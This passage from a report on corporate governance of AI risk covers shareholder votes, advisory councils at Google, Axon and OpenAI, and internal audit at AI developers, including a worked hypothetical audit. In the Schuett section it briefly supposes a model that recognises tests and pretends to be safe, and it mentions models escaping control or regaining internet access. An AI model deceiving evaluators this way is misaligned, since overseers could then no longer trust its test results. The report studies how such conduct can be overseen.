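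SHARE also pointed out that Microsoft and Meta both name AI in a committee charter. It cited a 2026 survey by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, in which almost half of the US investors who responded wanted board oversight of AI written into a charter or similar document.

Alphabet replied that AI was part of nearly everything it did and affected privacy, competition, child safety, human rights and its reputation. It said the whole board therefore discussed AI regularly, and that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks changed. It added that its directors' technical knowledge made more detailed rules unnecessary.

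Alphabet has a point that these risks are connected. If a Google model broke into another company's network, the directors would have to deal with security, legal liability, customers and regulators at the same time. A narrow safety committee might understand the model but miss the legal consequences. An existing committee can also use its established right to question managers immediately, whereas a new one might spend its first year settling its powers.

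But Alphabet's answer is mostly about AI strategy. A board can discuss AI at every meeting but spend the time on data centers, competitors and revenue. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors talked about airplanes constantly but set aside no regular time for safety. Flexible wording has the same weakness because it allows a committee to consider a dangerous model but doesn't require it to.

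Naming AI in a charter would be only a small improvement. Meta's charter lists AI among four subjects, but an outsider still cannot tell whether the committee has ever examined a model's ability to cause serious harm. A charter would need to require something specific, such as a briefing before each major release. Proposal 12 included no such requirement. It was also directed at the audit committee, although Alphabet had just moved most legal and policy risks to the risk committee.

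### How founders' votes affect the result

Alphabet's shareholders rejected Proposal 12 on June 5, 2026. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 percent of the votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none.

Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimated how other shareholders voted by assuming every Class B share supported the board and subtracting those votes.

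| Proposal | Support in the official result | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes decided the proposal on equal voting, but Proposal 12 would have failed even without them. The estimate could be somewhat off if some Class B shareholders abstained or opposed the board, but hardly by enough to change that conclusion. Most outside investors apparently accepted Alphabet's argument or did not think a charter change was worth supporting. They were much more willing to ask for a report, because they could get information without telling the board how to organize itself.

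The antitrust settlement explains Alphabet's new risk committee better than Proposal 12 does. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had moved the company before the vote, because Alphabet cited the committee in its reply. This is unlikely. The proposal includes a complaint about the charter changes of October 2025, so its proponents must have finished it after Alphabet had created the committee.

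Such proposals can fail at companies without a controlling founder, such as Amazon. In 2024, Amazon's board opposed a shareholder proposal for a new board committee on AI, and the proposal received about a tenth of the vote.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta makes the outcome of any shareholder vote he cares about predictable. In 2026 investors proposed a report on the data Meta uses for AI and an assessment of how its chatbots affect privacy. Meta opposed both, pointing to the Audit & Privacy Committee's existing oversight. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to support another proposal, which would have made Meta publish voting results by share class. Directors would then have had to answer publicly for outside investors' views, even when those investors lost the vote. Meta replied that its existing disclosures were enough.

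Microsoft has one class of common stock and no controlling founder, so its shareholder votes show investors' views more directly. *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025), from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft for much the same report on AI data that Alphabet and Meta shareholders later considered. Another proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers who use its technology to violate human rights, drew more than 26 percent support in 2025. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, supports a new version of that proposal that covers the misuse of AI and cloud services, including by armies. Shareholders will vote on the new version on December 8, 2026.

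Even a majority vote for such a request would not normally bind the board, but would mainly put pressure on directors. Investors may soon find it harder to get their proposals to a vote. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported that the SEC was moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, but Microsoft agreed to keep the existing rights through 2027.

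## Advisory councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI

Google created an outside advisory council on AI ethics in 2019 and closed it nine days later. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice on face recognition, but most of the board resigned in 2022 in a dispute over an armed drone. OpenAI has set up several outside groups since 2025, and the members of one unanimously opposed a planned product.

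None of these advisory councils could stop a product. Their influence depended on whether managers wanted their advice, and on what members could do in public if managers ignored it.

### Google's council of 2019

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, which internal groups had to apply. 9to5Google (2019) described a "responsible innovation team" that made the first assessments, while senior experts and executives handled the hardest cases.

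Google (2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and asked its members to consider "complex challenges" and offer diverse perspectives. They would meet four times that year, starting in April, and, according to The Japan Times (2019), publish a report at the end of the year. Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, wanted to see "what agenda they want to set", according to IT Pro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, so the members would have had some freedom to choose their subjects. But Google did not publicly commit to showing them products before launch or to answering their recommendations.

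Google chose all eight members. They included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, caused the most trouble.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019) and argued that the people she opposed were already among those most at risk from faulty or abusive AI. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people signed at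 first, including academics and others outside Google. James later wrote in The Washington Post that she had wanted to help make AI more responsible and had met with hostility.

Google ended its external advisory council on AI on April 4. In a note added to the original announcement, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the company wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

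The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened to it. Its collapse shows how much such a group depends on its reputation. An advisory council has little to offer a company once employees and the public reject it, whereas a board committee keeps its legal powers even if its members are unpopular. Google apparently hadn't checked the list of members with its own staff, who had forced it to abandon a military contract a year earlier.

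### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted much longer. The company created it in 2018 and recruited experts in technology, policing and privacy. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, provided staff support.

In June 2019 the board published its first report, which concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras. The members were particularly concerned about higher error rates for women and people of color. They also thought accuracy alone would not be enough, and that no police force should adopt the technology without the public's consent through a democratic process. Axon announced the same day that it would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being.

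Axon's decision to hold off on face recognition in its body cameras is one of the clearest known cases of a technology company following an ethics board's advice about a specific product. Axon was a leading supplier of body cameras, so the decision affected many police forces. But following the advice may not have cost the company much revenue. The technology still made too many mistakes to be an attractive product, San Francisco had banned its city departments from using face recognition a month earlier, and California's legislature was considering a ban on its use in body cameras. Axon might have waited without the board's advice, but it probably wouldn't have published the reasons in such detail.

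In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members who resigned credited the board with influencing Axon on face recognition, and also with the company's withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data and its support for laws on license plate readers.

### The Taser drone

In the spring of 2022, Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use it only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. Input's *Axon's ethics board resigns over CEO's dystopic Taser drone plan* described the margin as overwhelming. The minority had a serious argument, since a stun gun is much less likely to kill than a bullet.

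On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced a far more ambitious plan to develop armed drones, station them at schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. The chief executive, Rick Smith, wrote, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality" (quoted in Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). Smith believed that the drones could save lives and that the public needed to discuss them.

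The members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Many of them thought Axon was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. In Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they also accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. That complaint is more serious than the rejected vote, because an advisory board has to accept that a company will sometimes disagree with it, but cannot do its job if the company announces a product before asking for advice.

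Nine of the 13 members of Axon's ethics board resigned on June 6. The same day, Axon said it was "pausing work on" its Taser drone to consult more widely, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) also linked the pause to criticism from the company's advisers.

The resignations probably influenced Axon more than the vote had, although the company also faced ridicule in the press and objections from people who had never served on the board. Smith had rejected the criticism only days earlier. The members left together and published their reasons, which gave the criticism more weight because Axon itself had chosen them as experts.

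Their influence did not last as long. Axon had promised only to pause its plan for Taser-armed drones in schools, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones for police and military teams. Reilly drew attention to the purchase in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Sky-Hero's drones help teams see inside buildings, so buying the company did not by itself revive the plan for schools, but it gave Axon more of the expertise such a plan would need.

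Axon now has an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which includes academics and community leaders and comments on selected products. Like the old board, it can only advise. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this early field research and pointed out that the technology had improved since 2019, which is a fair reason to reconsider the question. But Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board and helped write the 2019 advice that Axon followed, argued that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert review.

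### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its expert council on well-being in October 2025, a month after the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbots' effects on young people. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* reported that the company faced mounting scrutiny over how it protected minors. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* noted that the eight original members came mainly from psychology, psychiatry and research on how people use computers. Ars Technica pointed out that none specialized in suicide prevention, although a family was suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

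OpenAI chose the council's members and kept responsibility for all decisions, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations. Members would also meet the teams they were advising. OpenAI did not promise them test results, data on users or a look at every relevant product before launch, so staff decide what they see.

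The best-documented influence of the council's members is on ChatGPT's parental controls, and it came before the council existed. Individual members informally advised OpenAI on which controls to build first and how to notify parents if a teenager appeared to be in distress. Their feedback changed the tone of those messages. This is a modest change, but it could matter a great deal to a frightened parent, and software engineers may get this sort of thing wrong. It shows that OpenAI found the experts useful, but it is little evidence for the value of organizing them into a council.

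#### The dispute over adult mode

On the day OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would begin to offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for "Adult Mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a reference to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

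OpenAI kept working on the feature but planned to limit it to text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The council's second fear was well founded, however. At one point OpenAI's age detection system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have exposed up to 12 million of them to the feature.

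The Decoder reported that OpenAI had since postponed the launch indefinitely but still intended to go ahead. The council may have contributed to the delay, but the faulty age checks were reason enough to wait, and OpenAI, which faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, did not need the council to recognize that. OpenAI is not publicly known to have changed anything because of the members' other objection, emotional dependence. Such a change would be better evidence of the council's influence, since more accurate age checks would not solve that problem.

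The episode also shows how little of the council's work reaches the public. OpenAI did not publish the members' objection, which became public only through a newspaper. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members instead of eight. No public evidence links either departure to adult mode.

### The Mission Advisory Council and other groups

Far less is publicly known about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to both the council and the Safety and Security Committee, so they evidently thought the council had some standing on safety. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who the council's members are, who appoints them, whether they come from outside the company or what information they receive. No product change is publicly linked to their advice.

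In April 2025, OpenAI set up a temporary commission on its nonprofit. Its convener was Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties, and its members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. The commission's main task was to gather views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could help with long-term social problems. At the time, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, a plan it later dropped. Fortune (2025) suggested that the well-known advisers could help the company look more committed to its charitable mission.

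The commission's report, published that July, went beyond philanthropy. It urged that a nonprofit keep control because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. This conclusion was more independent than Fortune's suspicion might have suggested. But OpenAI had already announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, so accepting the advice did not require it to change course. The commission had more visible influence on grants. Within days of receiving the report, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

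One commission member, Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, later joined the well-being council. His experience in pediatrics and public health is relevant there, but a company that repeatedly chooses advisers from the same circle may hear fewer unfamiliar objections.

In September 2026, OpenAI added an outside advisory group for mathematics after an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's purpose as guiding how the company reviews and communicates new results. Mathematicians can help a great deal with that work, but it differs from judging whether the model is safe.

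### Design choices that would have mattered

In their paper on ethics boards, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divided the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. The councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI differed considerably on some of these.

| Choice | Google's council | Axon's board | OpenAI's well-being council |
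|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Broad ethical questions about AI | Particular policing products | Effects of ChatGPT and Sora, a video app, on users |
| Legal structure | Set up and closed by Google | Set up by Axon, with staff from a university center | Set up by OpenAI |
| Membership | Eight people chosen by Google | 13 members in 2022 | Eight people chosen by OpenAI, six by June 2026 |
| Decisions | None, because it never met | Majority votes that did not bind Axon | Advice that does not bind OpenAI |
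| Resources | Four planned meetings | Staff support and published reports | Meetings with OpenAI's teams |

**Responsibilities.** According to the paper, an ethics board could advise directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, interpret a company's ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Axon's board was effective on face recognition partly because it answered a narrow question about a product, and anyone could see whether the company complied. Google's council might have written a thoughtful report on face recognition in general without giving Google a specific recommendation to accept or reject.

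If Google's council had been legally separate and independently funded, the company could not have closed it by posting a note on its blog. But James would also have kept her seat despite the protests, so this protection helps only if the original members are well chosen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar problem because its trustees choose their own successors.

A company can choose an advisory council's members itself, leave the choice to a separate committee, or choose the first few and let them recruit the rest. Google might have avoided its crisis by showing a list of candidates to employees and outside groups before announcing the members. It would still have had to decide whether a politically diverse council was worth a dispute with its staff, but it could have had that argument before asking eight people to publicly join.

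A company can strengthen an advisory council considerably without making its advice binding. If Axon had promised to wait 30 days after receiving the board's advice before announcing any new weapon, Smith could not have unveiled the school drones nine days after Uvalde, though he could still have rejected the advice once the 30 days were over. OpenAI could promise to publish the well-being council's formal recommendations and explain any it rejects, so that the public would not have to depend on leaks.

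Advisers need time, staff and information. A psychologist can recognize the danger of emotional dependence without seeing OpenAI's data, but she cannot find out that the age checks fail 12 percent of the time unless the company tells her or lets her test them. Pay is a harder problem, because unpaid members may have little time for the work, while generously paid ones may be reluctant to risk the income by objecting or resigning.

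### Do advisory councils restrain companies?

Critics regard advisory councils as a way for companies to gain respectability without giving up any control. A company benefits as soon as it announces a famous member, whether or not it ever takes that person's advice. The timing of the announcements often supports the critics' view. Google announced its council after a staff revolt, and OpenAI formed its well-being council during a federal inquiry. MIT Technology Review described Google's council as meant to help the company's public image.

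But companies often improve their safety practices under pressure too, so suspicious timing does not show that a council is useless. How a company responds when its advisers oppose something it wants is more informative. Axon announced its drones even though its advisers had voted against a much smaller project, and OpenAI kept developing adult mode after its advisers unanimously objected. Both companies later stopped, at least for a while, but other pressures could explain why.

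The first argument for the councils is that they provide knowledge the companies lack. Axon's engineers were unlikely to understand civil liberties as well as the law professors on its advisory board, and few people at an AI company have treated suicidal teenagers. Such advice is most useful when managers want to make a product safer but do not know how, as with the changes to OpenAI's parental messages. It is much less useful when managers understand the danger and have decided to accept it.

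In that situation, members can threaten to resign. Resignation can be a real sanction because it damages the reputation the company gained from having them as advisers. Nine experts who leave Axon's advisory board saying they have "lost faith" in the company do more damage than outside critics would. A company that knows this may privately drop a bad idea, so the threat could work without outsiders noticing.

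Members can carry out a threat to resign only once, and they lose their access when they do. Those who stay, or who replace them, may oppose the company less. A resignation also puts little pressure on the company if the public doesn't know who the members are, as seems to be the case with the Mission Advisory Council, or if members leave one at a time without explaining why.

Members also have to know about a danger before they can resign over it. A press release was enough for the public to see what was wrong with a Taser drone, but a flaw in an AI model may appear only in internal test results. Members of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group see such results but risk their jobs if they protest. Outside advisers can object more freely but usually see much less. To get both advantages, a company could give a few outsiders the same test reports as its internal group and let them say publicly,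 without revealing dangerous details, that they disagreed with a release.

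## The proposal for internal audit at AI developers

An internal audit unit tests whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board as well as to management. Its staff have the same access to the company as other employees, but managers cannot dismiss the unit's head on their own. Banks and listed companies have long used such units to check their accounts, computer systems and legal compliance. Several researchers want AI developers to use them to check safety too.

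A safety committee needs independent evidence because most of what it reads comes from the people it oversees. The executives who want to launch a model usually manage the staff who test it and summarize the results for the directors.

### How internal auditors answer to the board

The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's rules, defines internal auditing in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that helps an organization improve its governance, risk management and controls. To give assurance, auditors compare what a company does with agreed criteria, such as a law or the company's own policy. A gap between the two is a finding, and the auditors also look for its root cause. For example, if a safety framework requires two people to review every test of a model's biological weapons skills, but only one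 person reviewed the last three tests, that is a finding. The root cause might be that the second reviewer left in March and nobody took over the job.

The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. In the IIA's standards, "board" can also mean a committee with the right authority, typically the audit committee. A company could give that role to its safety committee for safety audits. The standards divide the main decisions between directors and management.

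| Matter | Board or committee | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit charter | Approves it | Comments on it |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves both | Gives its view of the company's risks |
| Appointment and removal of the chief audit executive | Authorizes both | Advises the board |
| The chief audit executive's pay and appraisal | Gives its views | Asks for the board's views |
| Access to records, staff and buildings | Asks whether anyone has restricted it | Helps to provide it |

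Pay is the weak point in this arrangement. An audit committee sets the outside auditor's fee, but the IIA's standards only require it to give its views on the chief audit executive's pay. A safety committee could go beyond the standards and set that pay itself.

The chief audit executive also needs a manager for everyday matters such as expenses, and the IIA prefers this to be the chief executive. It warns against having the chief audit executive report to a finance chief whose department they audit. An AI developer would create the same problem if its auditors reported to the head of safety and audited safety tests.

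Several other rules protect the auditors' judgment. The directors should meet the chief audit executive without management at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Auditors should not audit an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months, because they are presumed to be biased. If the chief audit executive thinks managers have accepted more risk than the company's limits allow, and senior management does not resolve the matter, she must take it to the board.

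The directors are then responsible for resolving it. Internal auditors can inform and recommend, but they cannot stop a release, so a committee without that power would not gain it by hiring them. The standards are also professional rules, not law. If a company refuses to let its auditors meet the board in private, the chief audit executive can record that the unit does not meet the standards but cannot force the company to change.

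### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He describes the directors' dependence on executives for information as a principal-agent problem, in which the people who do the work know far more than those who oversee it. When a chief risk officer reports how dangerous a model is, a chief audit executive can tell the directors how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

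Schuett thinks AI makes this difficulty worse. Models can gain dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, users can get around safeguards, and thieves can steal a model and spread it. Developers have little historical data on such risks, so they depend on new and unproven tests. He gives four reasons why those tests may mislead a board, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- Staff may never test for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out what other developers run.
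- A model may behave differently in the real world than in a laboratory. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show how much weight the early ones deserve.
- The people who build a model often test it as well, and they want to release it. Auditors could sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations.
- Most tests record what a model does but not why, so a model that recognized a test could pretend to be safe. Auditors with enough technical skill could test whether the model is able and inclined to deceive.

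Predicting test results and detecting deception are research problems, and most auditors have no training in them. Checking whether staff follow the company's safety framework is much closer to ordinary audit work. Schuett points out that these frameworks can require a developer to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could read the documents, attend the meetings and interview staff to find out whether anyone had seriously considered that the safeguards might be inadequate.

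He also suggests that internal audit could receive complaints from employees. An engineer could report a dangerous model to an auditor without taking secrets outside the company, and the auditor could take the matter to the directors. US law already requires a similar confidential channel for accounting complaints. A committee could also ask its auditors to look into a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, rather than rely on the managers who dismissed them.

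Schuett thought it hard to tell whether internal audit would have made any difference at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman. Later testimony suggests that a routine audit of approvals could have helped by uncovering Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the required review. The directors would then have had a documented case to raise with management.

#### Friction, capture and scarce skills

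Internal audit takes up senior researchers' time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, and that correcting them could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that delays can also benefit developers, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. A company in a close race may still fear delay more than a flawed launch.

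Managers may also capture the auditors, meaning they gain enough informal influence over them to soften their work. A formal reporting line to the board cannot fully prevent this, because auditors eat lunch with the people they audit, may hope to move into other jobs at the company and often own its stock. Schuett therefore considers outside reviewers an important addition.

The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests hiring some professional auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI specialists in auditing. Some of these specialists would probably come from the developer's own safety teams, and under the IIA's 12-month rule they could not immediately audit the work they know best.

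Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. The association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and preventing fraud is a different task from judging whether a model could escape human control. His argument is strongest when auditors have clear criteria. If a framework allows a company to "consider" a pause, an auditor can do little more than confirm that someone considered it.

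### Four choices in setting up the unit

Schuett did not explain how the unit would work from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for four decisions: what to audit, whom to employ, how often to audit and what information to give the auditors. It rates many of the options low, medium or high on factors such as cost and security risk. The ratings are judgments that draw on professional standards and earlier research, not measurements from AI companies.

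An audit can examine a model, the systems around it or how people make decisions about it. Auditing a model means checking, for example, whether tests detect its dangerous abilities and whether filters block harmful answers. This is the most direct approach, but it needs scarce experts and can hold up a launch. The results also go out of date quickly, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

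Auditing the systems around the model covers matters such as who can copy it, whether staff would notice misuse and how they would respond. Auditors can borrow established methods from computer security, and their findings last longer. But auditors may learn that staff would catch an attack on the model's safeguards and still not know how often such attacks succeed.

Governance audits check who makes decisions, what information they have and whether they follow the rules. They are the cheapest audits because they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can give false reassurance. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known security flaws, which hackers exploited in 2017.

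The authors conclude that a developer needs audits at all three levels, and that systems and governance matter more as models improve. If a model is too weak to cause a disaster, an accurate test of its abilities may be enough reassurance. For a more capable model, safety depends on filters, security and the people who decide when to release it.

An AI developer can employ its own internal auditors or hire an outside firm. Its own auditors know how the company works and can stay within its secure systems, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it would have to see sensitive information and might be lenient with a client it hopes to sell consulting to. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and did most of it in-house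 by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits, mainly because this lets the company control access to its secrets. An outside expert might test a filter directly but rely on the chief audit executive's verified answers about how the company protects its model weights (the files someone would need to copy the model). Outside experts also bring skills the permanent staff lack, make the results more credible and cost nothing when the company does not need them.

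This compromise can make it unclear who is responsible for a finding or for making sure that managers act on it. The outside experts also depend on one employee for facts they cannot check. If the chief audit executive has come under managers' control, the names of well-known outside experts could make a poor audit look credible. A committee can reduce this danger by meeting the outside experts directly and asking what they were unable to see.

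**How often to audit.** The IIA requires the chief audit executive to reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and suggests revising the audit plan as often as monthly where conditions change fast. Revising the plan takes fairly little work, but an audit can occupy auditors and safety staff for weeks. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits.

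Risks can also change between audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The proposal therefore recommends annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for selected areas that change quickly. After an unexpected event, auditors could carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

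Even that would have been too slow at OpenAI in July 2026, when models regained internet access a day after staff resumed testing. Automated checks can run continuously and might raise an alarm in time, but someone then has to audit the checking software.

Auditors can learn what a company intends from its policies and organization charts, and how its controls are supposed to work from its written procedures. Interviews and incident records show what people actually do. Technical evidence, such as system logs, test results and the model itself, shows whether automated safeguards work. At Boeing, for example, documents would have shown the rule on recording removed parts, but only evidence from the factory could have revealed that workers sometimes ignored it.

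The most informative evidence is often the most dangerous to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access the job requires. Auditors could examine the most sensitive material in a "clean room", a secure environment with no outside connection and no way to copy files. Companies can also limit how long an auditor has access and how much data they can request. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research study the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

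If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. Directors who see that phrase in a report should ask who refused access and why.

### A year of audits at an invented developer

Tarn is a hypothetical AI developer with 900 employees. Major releases need approval from the board's safety committee, which can also suspend a model. The chief audit executive has a small staff and a budget for outside specialists, which together give her 600 working days for the year.

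She first lists the ways Tarn's models could cause a disaster and scores each for likelihood and impact. She then traces how each could happen. For a user to carry out a major cyberattack with Tarn's model, Tarn would have to underestimate the model's skills in testing, its filters would have to let the requests through, and its staff would have to miss the misuse or respond too late. Each step has a control that should prevent the harm, so each is a candidate for an audit. Gomez and colleagues describe this method and give sample audits of 80 to 100 days, which are the basis for some of the figures in Tarn's plan.

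| When | Question | Level | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Do tests measure the model's cyberattack skills accurately? | Model | 100 |
| April to June | Did the required safety approvals come before each release? | Governance | 60 |
| April to June | Could staff contain a serious incident? | System | 80 |
| July to September | Who could copy the model's weights? | System | 90 |
| October to December | Do the filters stop determined users? | Model | 100 |
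| All year | Have managers fixed earlier problems? | All | 50 |
| All year | Reserve for urgent reviews | Any | 120 |

The IIA's standards require her to explain why the plan leaves out any high-risk area. She tells the committee that she has no days left to audit how Tarn filters dangerous material from its training data. The members approve the plan and ask her to put that audit first next year.

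#### Checking the approvals

Tarn's safety framework requires a final test report, the safety chief's signature and the committee's approval before customers can use a major new model or upgrade. The second audit checks whether these requirements were met. One of the auditors managed product launches until eight months ago, so the chief audit executive assigns the audit to others.

The product team hands over a list of nine major releases from the past 12 months. The auditors check the list by searching the system logs for every change to the models available to customers, and find 46. The product team had classified the other 37 as minor, which meant they needed no approval. The auditors decide to examine all nine listed releases and a random sample of 15 minor changes.

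For each listed release, the auditors compare the launch time in the logs with the times of the signature and the committee's vote. To check whether Tarn released the same model that staff tested, they compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. For the minor changes, they read the technical descriptions and interview six launch managers.

Seven of the nine listed releases meet every requirement. One went live 31 hours before the safety chief signed. Another had all its approvals, but the fingerprints show that staff had tested an earlier version of the model.

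Three of the 15 minor changes in the sample are major under the framework's own definition, because they let the model run code or use customers' accounts without supervision. With such a small sample, the total among all 37 could plausibly be anywhere from three to 15, so the auditors check the remaining 22 and find four more. None of the seven major changes had gone to the committee.

Of the 16 releases that needed approval, seven (44 percent) complied fully. If the auditors had relied on the product team's list, they would have reported seven out of nine (78 percent) and missed the most serious problem.

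They find no sign that anyone meant to deceive the committee. Launch managers decided for themselves whether an upgrade was major, and the launch software did not check for approvals. Four of the seven unapproved upgrades are still in use, so the chief audit executive calls the committee's chair the same day instead of waiting for the final report.

#### The report and the follow-up

The report to the committee fits on one page.

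| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Nine of 16 major releases did not meet the approval rules |
| Effect | Customers are using four upgrades that the committee never reviewed |
| Root cause | Launch managers classify their own upgrades, and the software does not check for approvals |
| Recommendation | Have the safety team classify upgrades, and make the software block major releases that lack approval |
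| Management's response | Agrees, but disputes one case because only 40 customers had access |
| Owner and deadline | Head of product engineering, September 30 |

The chief audit executive keeps the disputed case in the report because the framework makes no exception for small trials. She tells the committee about the disagreement in a private session, where the members also ask whether anyone pressured her staff. The auditors can only make recommendations, so the committee itself orders a review of the four upgrades within two weeks and suspends the one that can use customers' email accounts until the review is complete.

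In November the auditors check whether the repair works. They attempt ten dummy launches without approvals. The software blocks nine, but the tenth gets through by a route meant for urgent security fixes. All 12 real changes since the start of October have the right classification and approvals. The chief audit executive reports that managers have fixed most of the problem, but she keeps the finding open and agrees on a new deadline of January 31.

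This audit cannot show whether the committee was right to approve the other releases. The committee would pass the audit even if it had discussed each release for only five minutes before voting. The auditors may also hesitate to criticize the committee, which has a say in whether their boss keeps her job.

### Outside compliance reviews

An outside reviewer can examine the committee's own conduct more freely than internal audit can. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines compliance reviews, in which an independent organization checks whether a developer follows its own framework. It distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. A company with weak rules could therefore easily pass a compliance review.

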